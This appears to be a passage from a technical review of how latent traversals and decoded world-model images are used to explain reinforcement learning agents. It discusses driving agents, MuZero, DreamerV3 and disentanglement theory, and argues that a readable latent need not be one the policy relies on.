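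*Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (2019) describes a decoder trained on the encoder of a car-racing agent. The decoder produced recognisable images of the road, but the paper notes that this does not directly explain how the agent uses the latents to drive. The paper also maps the latents from one drive onto a plane, where situations calling for a right turn cluster together. This result is more closely related to behaviour, though the clusters could also arise simply because roads that bend right look alike.

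Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, took the missing step and sent altered latents to the part of the network that steers. Their system isn't a reinforcement learning agent, since it learned to imitate human steering from five hours of recordings, but their procedure would work for one. It has 32 latents and a small steering controller of 19 neurons. For each latent, they moved the value up and down by two standard deviations, and recorded the steering command for the original latents (y⁰), the raised value (y⁺) and the lowered value (y⁻). The latent's impact score is

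I = (|y⁺ − y⁰| + |y⁻ − y⁰| + |y⁺ − y⁻|) / 3.

If the command is 0 at first, 0.3 after the rise and −0.1 after the fall, the score is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.27.

The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 on the 10% of images where the system predicted human steering worst, compared with 0 to 0.5 on the 10% where it predicted best. The second latent stood out among the difficult images. This test measures reliance directly, at least for a single steering command. It used recorded frames, so changing a command never changed where the car went. The meaning of the second latent is much less certain. The authors suggest that its variability may reflect unexpected conditions or moving obstacles, but this is a guess.

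These two driving studies also use "standard deviation" differently. Kargar and Kyrki used the spread of a latent's values across the training data, while Bairouk and colleagues used σ, the encoder's noise for one particular image. With σ, a shift of two standard deviations would move a precise latent with a σ of 0.1 by 0.2, and an unused latent with a σ close to 1 by about 2. This moves the most informative latents least, so their impact scores may be too low compared with the others. Kargar and Kyrki's measure has the opposite effect and hardly moves unused latents.

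### Which latents get into the paper

Kargar and Kyrki's paper shows traversals for the fourth, seventeenth and twentieth latents, and refers readers to a video for more examples. It gives no rule for choosing those three. Some of the 20 latents had almost no spread, and changing them had no effect, so leaving those out is harmless. But the reader can't tell whether the three are typical of the remaining latents or the clearest examples.

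*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025), which is about image models rather than agents, says it will show "some of the more meaningful traversals we could find" across all its VAEs. Many authors probably select traversals this way without saying so. This may do little harm in a paper about image models, but it matters a great deal for a claim about an agent's behaviour. Suppose a policy relies on two of its 20 latents, and the authors show three that they picked because their traversals were clear. If the clarity of a latent's traversal is unrelated to whether the policy relies on that latent, the chance that the policy relies on none of the three is (18 × 17 × 16) / (20 × 19 × 18), or about 72 per cent.

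Bairouk and colleagues automated the work to avoid hand-picking. For each latent, their program decodes one image with the latent raised and another with it lowered, subtracts one image from the other, and keeps the pixels that differ most. An image-segmentation network then names what those pixels belong to, such as road or vehicle. The program covers every latent without anyone having to look at the images. However, it rescales the differences before keeping the top tenth of pixels, so even a latent that barely changes the image gets a label, although the researchers wanted a tool that could detect uninformative latents.

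A better way to choose which latents to show would be to rank them by their effect on the agent's action before looking at any images. Researchers could then publish the traversals of the top few, whether or not anyone can interpret them. Finding that the top few are uninterpretable would also be useful. Bairouk and colleagues had almost everything they needed to use this method.

### Running the policy at each latent value

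Other researchers leave out the decoder and observe what the agent does at each value of a latent. *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior* (2017), an early example, trained a policy to imitate several kinds of driver and gave it a latent for driving style. The experimenters ran 100 five-second drives at each setting of the latent. The setting significantly affected speed, and cars set to "aggressive" followed the vehicle in front much more closely than cars set to "speeder".

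Hayat, Singh and Namboodiri (2019), in *InfoRL*, used a similar approach in reinforcement learning. Their policy receives the state and a randomly drawn latent code. A second network is trained to recover the code from the state and the action, and the policy receives extra reward when the recovery succeeds. This encourages the policy to produce different behaviour for different codes. They also changed the ordinary rewards so that several ways of doing a task receive the same reward. For example, a simulated four-legged ant receives the same reward for walking away from its starting point in any direction.

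They ran the ant with code values from −0.25 to 1.25, beyond the training range of 0 to 1, in steps of 0.05. They measured its heading over ten episodes for each value and found that it varied with the code. When they raised the code every 50 steps during an episode, the ant's path changed. In two simulated walking robots, the code varied the speed. For a robot arm with two, three or four possible targets, the code had as many possible values as there were targets. Over 100 episodes per value, it clearly separated the targets that the arm reached.

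These traversals measure behaviour directly, as a heading, speed or target, so readers don't have to infer it from a picture. They can check the label "direction", for example, against an angle in degrees. The latent code is a good explanation of why the ant went north rather than east, particularly since the reward was the same either way.

But the code is a command from outside, not a compressed observation, so it doesn't represent what the ant detects and can't explain why the ant lifted a particular leg or stumbled. Hayat and colleagues also trained the policy so that the code would influence its behaviour, much as Yang and colleagues built the action into their latents. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they then measured whether the policy had learned this.

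*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) uses labels to learn interpretable latents. Its dataset pairs images and labels them with answers to simple questions, such as which image shows the door open wider, and an encoder learns a separate latent for each labelled factor. About 1,024 labelled pairs were generally enough for the paper's tasks. A robot-arm policy then receives an image and a latent goal, such as the position to which it should push a block, and earns more reward the closer the encoded scene is to that goal.

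After training, the experimenters ran the policy over a grid of latent goals and compared each goal with the block's final position. With one block on the table, the correlations were 0.95 for one coordinate and 0.94 for the other. With three blocks, they were 0.78 and 0.89. The paper also reports correlations between the encoder's latents and the true position of the same block in an image, which were 0.96 and 0.92 with three blocks. The first latent coordinate therefore matches the block's position in an image closely but predicts where the robot will push the block noticeably less well. This may be because the arm is bad at pushing one block past two others. Whatever the cause, testing only the encoder would have overstated how well the latent predicts what the robot does.

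The paper's comparison with an earlier method, SkewFit, is less informative. SkewFit uses an ordinary VAE, whose latents have no labels, so the experimenters picked the latents that correlated best with the block's true position. This choice favours SkewFit, which still scored only 0.44 and 0.38 with three blocks. But the 95 per cent intervals around those scores, ±1.05 and ±1.44, are so wide that both extend beyond the possible range of a correlation, −1 to 1.

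### Work from 2025 and 2026

Few traversal studies of reinforcement learning agents seem to have appeared in 2025 and 2026. Saulières's survey lists three works on visualising latent spaces, all on Atari agents and none later than 2019. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated overview, describes three approaches. The research group that wrote it knew of no other papers that focus on the topic.

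Researchers still train agents with disentangled latents, but often so that the agents learn faster or transfer to new tasks. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) trains a β-VAE on videos and transfers its latents to an agent's world model. Two papers develop the distinction between what an agent controls and what it doesn't. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2026) learns variables that the agent can control independently, because algorithms given such variables need much less experience. *CausalDreamer* (2026) sorts latents into four groups, according to whether the agent controls them and whether they matter for reward. Yang and colleagues' latents carry no information about which of them matter for reward. Knowing this would help with explanation, although a latent can predict reward without affecting the policy.

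Other recent work casts doubt on looking for an explanation by changing one latent at a time. *CLAW* (2026) learns latent codes for actions from recorded behaviour. Performance fell smoothly when the codes were corrupted, and the paper concludes that the relevant information is spread across the latent space, not concentrated in isolated codes. If an agent's observations are encoded in the same way, each single traversal will show only a small part of what drives the action. *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis* (2026) encodes whole policies as latents. It finds that the way a standard VAE arranges them bears little relation to the returns they earn, and concludes that reconstruction alone isn't enough to align latents with return.

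Traversals usually start with a chosen latent and examine what it does. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) instead uses a robot policy's derivatives to compute the direction in which to move the latents, then decodes the result. The decoded images show the robot's hand in a shifted position. Because the policy determines the direction, the images at least show something to which its output is sensitive, which a hand-picked latent can't guarantee.

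*Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the most careful traversal among the recent papers, although it studies a network that generates traffic scenarios rather than an agent. The study changes one latent at a time and extracts physical parameters from each decoded scenario. It calculates how strongly each parameter correlates with the latent, fits curves to see whether the response is linear, and checks the effect of changes to the latent as small as 0.1. The same analysis would work on Yang and colleagues' agent, with action probabilities in place of the physical parameters. It would show which latents affect the policy, in which direction and by how much.

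## Evidence from visual decoders

A latent traversal shows what a decoder produces when someone changes a latent by hand. A decoder can also run while the agent acts, turning the latents into a picture at every step. Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) did this for a simulated car in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their decoder outputs a labelled map of the traffic from the same latents that the policy acts on. They claim that the map better explains how the car "reasons about the driving environment".

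### A driving agent with a decoded map

The car drives in CARLA, a driving simulator, through a virtual town with about 6 km of roads and 100 other vehicles. At each step it receives two 64-by-64-pixel images. One comes from a front camera, and the other is an overhead view of what a laser scanner (lidar) detects around the car, with the planned route in blue. An encoder combines these images with the previous latent state and the last action to produce a new latent state of 288 numbers.

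Two decoders work from this latent state. The first reconstructs the camera and lidar images. The second draws a map from above, with roads and lane markings, the route, a green box for each surrounding road user and a red box for the car itself. For each step in a recorded sequence, training tries to increase

log p(x | z) + log p(m | z) − KL(q ‖ p)

where x stands for the sensor images, m for the correct map and z for the latent state. The KL term compares the latent state that the encoder infers from the new images (q) with the one that the world model predicted from the previous state and action (p). Alongside this, a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic trains the policy. The simulator supplies the correct map during training only. Afterwards the decoder has to draw it from the latents.

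Chen and colleagues compared their agent with four standard algorithms (DQN, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic on its own), which used the same encoding layers and a memory but no decoder. Their agent did far better, and they report that the four "almost do not work at all". They also trained a version that had to reconstruct only its sensor images, without the labelled map, and it still beat the four algorithms easily. So the map, which is there to inform people, wasn't what made the car drive well.

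Over 10,000 frames, the colour values in the decoded map differed from those in the correct map by an average of 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues call this high accuracy, but the score averages over 12,288 colour values, most of which have nothing to do with other cars. If a car covers 18 pixels (an invented number), leaving it out of the map adds at most 0.0044 to the error. An average error of 0.032 could therefore include seven such omissions in every frame. They also give no score for a trivial map, such as the average of all the training maps, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the latents.

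Some of the rest may come from what the decoder memorised in training. The decoded maps show intersection layouts that aren't directly visible in the sensor images, which the paper presents as a strength. But the car was apparently trained and tested in the same town, so the decoder could have learned the town's few kilometres of road and reproduced the right junction from a rough estimate of the car's position. The route is even easier to decode, because it is already in the lidar image.

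The most persuasive decoded maps come from two crashes, where errors in the map would account for the car's actions. In one, the car hit another vehicle at an intersection, and the map showed no vehicle there. In the other, it hit a vehicle that was partly in the car's lane, and the map showed that vehicle fully inside its own lane. The paper suggests that the first error occurred because the sensor images were too coarse, and the second because such situations were too rare in the training data.

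### Map and action as two outputs of one latent state

In this system the latent state produces the map and, separately, the action. In symbols,

p(a, m | z) = π(a | z) · p(m | z)

so once the latent state z is fixed, the map m carries no further information about the action a. A correct map shows that the latent state contains the positions of the other cars, in a form that the map decoder can use. It doesn't show which part of the latent state set the action.

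Suppose the latent state encodes a vehicle ahead twice, as a distance from the lidar and as a patch of colour from the camera. The map decoder uses the distance, but the policy has learned to brake for the patch of colour. In normal daylight the two agree, so the map is correct and the car brakes at the right moment. Then the car meets a vehicle whose colour blends into the road. The map still shows a green box in the right place, but the car drives into the vehicle. Anyone who reads the map afterwards will conclude that the car detected the vehicle and failed to brake for some other reason.

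In their overview *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) object that this method leaves the decision-making process itself unexplained. They class its explanations as reactive, which means they refer only to the immediate situation, rather than proactive, which would mean they refer to later consequences. Even the reactive label overstates what the method explains, since a map with a pedestrian on it doesn't show that the car stopped because of the pedestrian.

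Chen and colleagues had already conceded in their conclusion that the method gives no "intuition about how it makes the decisions", because the policy chooses its actions without using the world model to look ahead. But just before this, they say that the map explains how the policy behaves in response to its surroundings, and the objection applies to that claim.

The best defence of visual decoders is that a decoded map is useful even if it explains only part of what happened. Engineers who build driving systems from separate modules routinely ask whether a crash began in perception or in planning. A decoded map lets them ask the same question about a single network. They can look first at the sensors and training data if the map omits the other vehicle, or at the policy and reward if the map is right.

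This works only if map errors and driving errors tend to occur together, and two crashes are too few to establish that. A better test would compare how often the map lacks a nearby vehicle in crashes with how often it lacks one when the car drives past safely. If the two rates are similar, a vehicle missing from the map is weak evidence about the cause of a crash. The simulator records every vehicle's position, so these rates would have been easy to measure.

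The system could also have produced something closer to a proactive explanation. Its world model predicts the next latent state for any action, so the decoder could draw one map of the predicted state after braking and another after driving on. But the policy, like that of Yang and colleagues' agent, never compares such predictions. Some other agents do choose actions by predicting their outcomes.

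### Why MuZero's latents need not resemble the game

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced for board games and Atari, is the best-known agent of this kind. It has three networks. The encoder turns an observation into a latent state. The dynamics network, or world model, takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes any latent state and outputs a policy and a value. Before each move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many action sequences in the dynamics network, averages the predicted values along each branch, and favours the branches that look best. A decoder for these predicted states would show positions that played a part in the decision.

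Training gives no reason to expect a recognisable picture, though. It starts from a recorded position, applies the recorded actions for K steps inside the dynamics network, and adds up the errors:

L = Σ_k [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ]

together with a small penalty on large weights. The correct value comes from the rewards that followed, and the correct policy from the tree search. No term compares a latent state with an image. If a game's programmer changed the background from brown to green, all the targets would stay the same, and the latents wouldn't need to contain the colour at all. Researchers call such a world model value-equivalent, because it only has to be right about value.

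The loss also has no term comparing a predicted latent state with the encoding of the frame actually observed. The predicted state and the encoding must both lead to the right values, but they can lie in different regions of the latent space.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots such latents for MountainCar, a task in which a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth until it reaches the top of a hill. The true state consists of the car's position and velocity. The researchers gave MuZero a four-dimensional latent state and projected it into three dimensions with principal component analysis. The projection recovered much of the true state in a heavily warped form, although MuZero had never been trained to predict it. States with similar values lay close together, while states with nearly the same position and velocity lay far apart if one was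 about to reach the goal and the other needed a long detour first.

These latents are organised around progress in the task, which is arguably closer to a reason for acting than a picture of the scene is. They are also harder to interpret. A person can name a feature such as "ball height", but the MountainCar plots make sense only because the researchers could colour each point by its value and already knew the true state.

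The plots also showed that the dynamics network's predicted states diverge from the encoder's states. The researchers plotted one successful drive twice, once by encoding every observation and once by encoding only the first and predicting the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted states seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space, and this happened again in other runs. If a decoder is added after training and learns only from encoded observations, there is therefore no reason to expect it to draw the predicted states, which the search depends on, correctly.

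De Vries and colleagues added a decoder during training, with a penalty whenever it failed to recover the true observation from a predicted latent state. This brought the two paths closer together. The decoder gave no clear benefit in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole. In MountainCar, the agent learned faster and reached the same final performance. So a decoder can change how an agent learns, and people then read the latents of the altered agent. MuZero trained without the decoder may have organised its latents differently.

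### What the decoder draws and what MuZero plays

Three years later, in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with and without a decoder on each of two board games and three Atari games. The board-game scores are Elo ratings, which measure relative strength, with the version without a decoder set at 1000.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
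| Go (9×9 board) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4529 | 3733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The researchers conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect play, which agrees with an earlier finding by Hamrick and colleagues. The table alone isn't enough to establish this, because each entry seems to come from a single trained agent. Results from further Go agents are better evidence. When the researchers varied the weights of the decoder and of a second penalty, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend, so a gap of 89 points could easily be due to chance.

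The decoded pictures were good for board games and worse for Atari. When the decoder worked directly from the encoder's output, it placed the stones correctly in positions from late in training and got the outlines of most Atari objects right, but it did poorly on small moving objects. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man were blurred, the ball in Pong was faint, and the ball was missing from the decoded pictures of Breakout. Frames from early in training, which the finished agent would rarely encounter, came out worse in every game.

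Predicted states add another source of error. The dynamics network was trained by running it for five steps at a time. In the Atari games, frames decoded from states predicted five steps ahead still followed the real game, but when the network ran on from the start of an episode, the decoded frames diverged widely from it. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded games stayed close to the real ones for much longer, although individual boards became blurred by about 20 steps.

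The decoded frames don't show everything MuZero relies on in Breakout. The agent scored 359, compared with about 30 for a professional human tester, and it could not have done so without some information about where the ball was. The search and the policy receive only the latents, so the latents must carry information about the ball that the decoder fails to draw. Again, this is probably because the ball covers so few pixels.

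A second set of Breakout agents also shows no sign that better decoded frames go with better play. Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder's error in training from 1 to 35. The decoded frames were mostly wrong at weights of 15 and below, and much better at 25 and above. With the second penalty, on disagreement between predicted and encoded latents, the agents scored 384, 382, 359 and 359 as the weight rose. The highest-scoring agent's frames were mostly wrong, though differences in score of this size may well be noise.

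In Gomoku, where a player wins by placing five stones in a row, the researchers decoded the nodes of a search tree into images and compared each with the true board, which comes close to showing a decision in progress. The images were accurate for legal positions but blurred for impossible ones, such as a stone on an occupied point. The search also continued past the end of the game, because the dynamics network receives no signal that a game is over. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps beyond the end.

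So the search was using good values from states that the decoder could hardly reconstruct. Someone who looked only at the decoded images would think that the agent had lost track of the state in these branches, even though the values showed no problem.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength despite its faulty predictions to averaging in its search. When the search averages predicted values over a branch, errors in opposite directions cancel. They measured this directly in Go, where averaging over many steps made the error much smaller. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within bounds. The cancelling has limits, since the agents for Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man played worse when the search grew to thousands of simulated moves.

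A single decoded branch is easy to follow and can look like the agent's plan, but the agent chooses its move using averages over many branches, including blurred and impossible ones. An explanation of the move would have to show how the branches for two candidate moves differed in value, and the decoded images could only illustrate that difference.

### Strong agents with weak world models

Dreamer-type agents seem better suited to decoding. DreamerV3, a widely used example, has a world model that predicts latent states and a decoder that is trained with it to reconstruct the observations, so there is no need to add a decoder afterwards. The policy acts on the latent state and trains on sequences that the world model generates. Anyone can decode these simulated games and watch them. If the agent learned from them, they might show what it predicts will happen when it moves up.

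In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (July 2026), Lu, Xia and colleagues tested how good such world models are. They retrained DreamerV3, DIAMOND, TWISTER, Simulus and STORM, five agents that learn a world model, practise in it, collect new experience in the real game, and repeat. DIAMOND generates images directly and gives them to its policy, so it has no latent dynamics to interpret. DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM predict latent states, and Simulus predicts discrete visual tokens.

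The researchers froze each world model after training and let a policy that another group had trained in the real game play inside it. Errors soon appeared in the frames. In the examples they show, the ball vanished in DreamerV3, and the player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND. In TWISTER the ball bounced off the paddle in an impossible way, and in Simulus it reversed direction for no reason. STORM's paddle did not respond properly to the actions. The examples don't cover all of each model's faults, since the same failure could occur in several models.

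The frames looked consistent when each agent's own policy played inside its own world model, which is how a researcher would normally watch them. Someone who judged the world model by these sequences would have no reason to suspect a problem.

In a stricter test, Lu and colleagues used the agent's original learning method to train a new policy from scratch inside each frozen world model, then had that policy play the real game. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. Random play scores about −20.7.

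| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen world model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The policies from DreamerV3 and STORM learned nothing of use. The other three learned something, but still lost badly. (DreamerV3's original policy also lost on average, so "strong agent" fits it poorly in this game.)

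Each row comes from a single training run, or seed, and the 20 games played for each score show only how much results vary from game to game. Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between seeds, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The direction of the difference is much more reliable. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on all 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark, leaving out DIAMOND because it needed more than two weeks of computing per game. The new policy scored lower than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. Variation between seeds can't plausibly explain lower scores in 93 of 104 comparisons.

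It is less certain what the gap means. A new policy starts by acting almost at random, so it visits situations that the trained agent had stopped visiting. A world model may be accurate only in the situations the trained agent still visits. STORM looks like a more extreme case. Its new policy scored exactly zero in 13 of the 26 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns over 10,000 points. That would fit a world model that ignores actions, because a policy can't learn which actions help if they don't change the model's predictions.

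The researchers suggest that the world model mainly supplies extra training data close to the agent's current behaviour, and that new experience keeps correcting the model. To test this, they froze the world model partway through training and continued training the policy. DreamerV3 fell from 1.0 to between −19 and −21, and DIAMOND from 20.8 to between 11 and 16. TWISTER declined less consistently, Simulus did not decline, and STORM's results fluctuated. The researchers call this partial support for their explanation, which seems right.

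A weak world model makes explanations that use decoded futures less reliable. The latent state for the current frame, and the image decoded from it, may still be accurate because the encoder updates that state with a new observation at every step.

During play, the policy maps the current latent state (or, in DIAMOND, the image) to an action without looking ahead. It learned from the world model's predictions earlier, during training. The world model changed many times over that period, so the policy learned most of its behaviour from predictions made by earlier versions of the model.

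The more serious reason is that a contrastive explanation depends on what would have followed from an action that the agent's own policy wouldn't have chosen. The experiments with the outside policy suggest that the world models fail in such futures. Lu and colleagues let the outside policy play for hundreds of steps, so the models may fail less after a short departure from the agent's usual play. Still, researchers would need to check a decoded image of such a future against the real game, and if they can run the real game, they don't need the image.

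Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (October 2026) report similar evidence outside Atari in *world2vec*. They measured how well several agents' world models predicted their own latent states one second ahead in three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. DreamerV3's predictions accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in its latents, and those of TD-MPC2, which plans with its world model, accounted for 16 per cent. Both agents earned high rewards, mostly between 740 and 910 out of 1000. The paper's new method, world2vec, accounted for 98 per cent of the variation but earned only 232 on the pole task, against 899 for DreamerV3.

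The comparison favours world2vec because the test data came from random actions. World2vec had trained on similar data, while the other two had trained on their own play. This weakness doesn't affect the pole result, where good prediction accompanied poor control. Schmidt and colleagues also tested whether two separately trained copies of the same model end up with equivalent latents, allowing for rotation, stretching and shifting. For DreamerV3, the match was only 43 per cent. A label given to a DreamerV3 latent after one training run may therefore not apply after the next.

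### What a picture adds and what it leaves out

Decoded pictures can mislead a viewer because they may contain things that the agent ignores or lack things that it uses. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported signs of both problems in *World Models* (2018), an early and influential design in which a VAE compresses each frame and a small controller acts on the latents and a memory. In a game based on Doom, their VAE reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which didn't matter for the task. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles that did matter. They attributed this to training the VAE on its own, without information about what would be useful later.

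The racing agent nevertheless drove well enough to count as having solved the game. Its controller depended entirely on what the VAE had encoded, so if the tiles weren't in the latents, the controller did without them, and the picture was accurate without them, however relevant they look to a person. The Breakout agent can't have done without the ball, so the picture that lacked it was misleading. Both pictures lack something that looks important, and a reader can't tell from the pictures alone which one is misleading.

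When the agent takes images as input, an experimenter can test for omissions fairly simply by replacing the real frames with the decoded ones and comparing the agent's actions. If the Breakout agent starts to miss the ball, the decoded frames lack something that it uses. Rupprecht and colleagues trained their decoder with a penalty based on a comparison of this kind. The test isn't perfect, because blurred frames might disturb the agent just by being unfamiliar.

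Chen and colleagues' car can't be tested this way because its policy takes camera and lidar images as input, not a map. The map also omits traffic lights by design, although the other cars in the town stop at red ones. The reward doesn't penalise running a red light, but a policy could still learn to slow down at one because crossing traffic is about to move. On the map, the car would then brake at an apparently empty junction for no visible reason.

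They did, however, train another version of the car that receives only the correct map as input, so its policy can't use anything the map leaves out, in the current frame or earlier ones. This version needs a separate perception system to produce accurate maps, which is the hand-built component the main design was meant to avoid. It also doesn't prevent the opposite error, because the policy can still ignore most of the map.

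Swapping frames won't reveal the opposite error, where the decoded frame contains much that the agent doesn't use. As long as the frame also contains everything the agent does use, the agent's actions stay the same. Detecting this error requires testing what the agent relies on, by changing the scene or the latent state itself. Researchers have made such edits in world-model agents.

How the latents were trained gives some idea of which error to expect. Latents trained on reconstruction tend to contain whatever fills many pixels, so the pictures decoded from them are likely to include things the policy ignores. A labelled map adds everything the researchers chose to label, including the lane markings behind the car. Latents trained on reward and value need not store the wallpaper, but they may store the ball in a form that is hard to decode into a picture.

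To make the decoder reproduce the ball in Pong more accurately, Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the pixels around it. New policies trained on images from the frozen world models then scored 6 to 12 points higher in four of the five cases, though all of them still lost on average. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each model's penalty weight using the same score that they report, and some policies fell back to −21 when the weight was poorly chosen. The ball now stayed visible in DreamerV3, while in Simulus the policy improved even though the frames looked no better.

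This method is sensible for building better world models, and the ball is an obvious choice in Pong. But it is circular as an explanation of an agent, because a person decides in advance what matters and then trains the decoder to draw it. The decoder would draw a sharp ball even for the hypothetical Pong agent that follows the left paddle.

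## Why a readable latent need not be one the agent relies on

The Pong agent that follows the left paddle is an invented example of a general problem. The decoded pictures don't depend on the policy's weights, so being able to read a latent doesn't show whether the agent relies on it, unless something in the training connects the two. A person who watches ordinary play may never notice that the agent isn't relying on the latent they can read.

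### Reading one of two correlated latents

Suppose the agent has a latent b for the height of the ball and a latent p for the height of the left paddle. In ordinary play, both have a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9 because the left paddle follows the ball. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent has only two actions. It moves up when p is above zero and down otherwise. A researcher who can read only b predicts that the agent will move up when b is above zero and down otherwise. How often is she right?

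One can write the ball latent as b = 0.9p + 0.436e, where e is standard normal and independent of p. Plot each frame as a point with coordinates p and e. The cloud of points is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The agent moves up in the half of the plane where p is positive. The researcher predicts "up" in the half where 0.9p + 0.436e is positive, and the borders of the two halves cross at an angle of arccos(0.9), about 26 degrees. She is wrong in two wedges of 26 degrees each, which together make up 14 per cent of the circle. For any correlation ρ, her chance of being right is

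1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

which for ρ = 0.9 is about 86 per cent.

In a prediction test on ordinary play, she would score 86 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing, so her explanation would look successful. If someone then broke the correlation, by freezing the left paddle or, in other games, by altering the levels, her accuracy would drop to 50 per cent, even though the decoder would still draw the ball at the correct height.

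A researcher who recorded both latents would catch the mistake, since p predicts every action. The mistake becomes harder to catch as the correlation between b and p rises. At a correlation of 0.99, b predicts 95.5 per cent of the actions, and at exactly 1, no recording of ordinary play could distinguish the two explanations.

A β-VAE's training objective pulls the latents towards independence, but it may not prevent a correlation as high as 0.9. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 12,000 models trained on images without labels. Heavier penalties generally made the sampled latents less dependent on each other but made their means more dependent. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

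Encoder noise can make correlated latents look almost independent. Suppose the means of two latents each have a variance of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.8 to each. The samples then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.18, but a policy that receives the means, like Kargar and Kyrki's driving policy, still gets inputs with a correlation of 0.9.

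### The same agent with rotated latents

Independent latents can mislead as well. Take the ball's height b and its horizontal position h, both standard normal and independent of each other. This agent relies only on height, and moves up when b is above zero. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u = (b − h)/√2

v = (b + h)/√2

The new latents u and v are also standard normal and independent. The decoder and the policy can each undo the rotation with different weights in their first layer, so every frame leads to the same image and action as before. The policy now moves up when u + v is above zero, which is equivalent to b being above zero. However, the traversals are different.

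| Latent changed | What the decoder draws as it increases | Can the action change? |
|---|---|---|
| b | The ball rises | Yes |
| h | The ball moves right | No |
| u | The ball rises and moves left | Yes |
| v | The ball rises and moves right | Yes |

A researcher looking at the original latents would conclude that the agent relies on height and ignores horizontal position, but if she looked at the rotated latents, she would conclude that it relies on two diagonal positions. The two agents play identically and their reconstructions match, so she couldn't use behaviour or reconstructions to tell which set of latents is right. A claim like "the agent relies on latent 3" therefore depends partly on which coordinates training happened to produce.

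The training objective does little to favour either agent here. The reward and the reconstruction term are the same for both, and so is the KL term if the encoder adds equal noise to b and h. A β-VAE favours one set of coordinates only when the noise is unequal, which is the mechanism Burgess and colleagues proposed. But a ball's height and horizontal position affect roughly the same number of pixels, so the noise is probably similar.

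A traversal gives the same pictures for both agents if the experimenter moves the latents in the direction that changes the policy's output fastest, as *Act to See, See to Act* did with a robot. The decoder then draws a rising ball in both cases. This works when the two latent spaces differ only by a rotation, but a transformation that also stretches or bends the space can change which direction is fastest.

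### What the disentanglement theorem rules out

Locatello and colleagues proved that the rotation is a special case of a much more general obstacle. Their theorem concerns d latents, where d is greater than 1, that are independent of each other. Their joint density is therefore a product, p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d). According to the theorem, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the latent space onto itself with both of these properties:

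- The transformed latents f(z) have exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every coordinate of f(z) responds to every coordinate of z. In symbols, ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, except on a set of points with probability zero.

If the latents are normally distributed, a suitable rotation is enough. For other distributions, one can transform each latent to make it normal, rotate the latents, and then undo the transformation.

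z and f(z) can generate the same images with the same probabilities, so a method that has only the images can't tell which one generated them. If the latents it finds are disentangled with respect to z, they are entangled with respect to f(z). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) add in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited images would not help.

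The theorem rules out only a disentangling method that works on arbitrary data without labels or further assumptions. It covers only independent latents, although the researchers expect a similar result for dependent ones. They also stress that real images have structure, and that a method may succeed if its built-in assumptions suit that structure.

In their experiments, the built-in assumptions weren't enough to give reliable results. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven image datasets, with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, and a good run with bad settings could easily beat a bad run with the best settings. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3 per cent of the time. They found no way to identify the good runs without labels. A researcher who trains several models and keeps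 the one with the clearest traversals is in effect supplying labels by eye.

The best reply to the theorem is that people who train agents usually have more than images to work with. A modest number of labels can rule out most of the rival codes, as in *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior*. Actions can help too. Yang and colleagues add the action "move right" to one chosen latent, which fits badly with a code that spreads the paddle's position over several latents.

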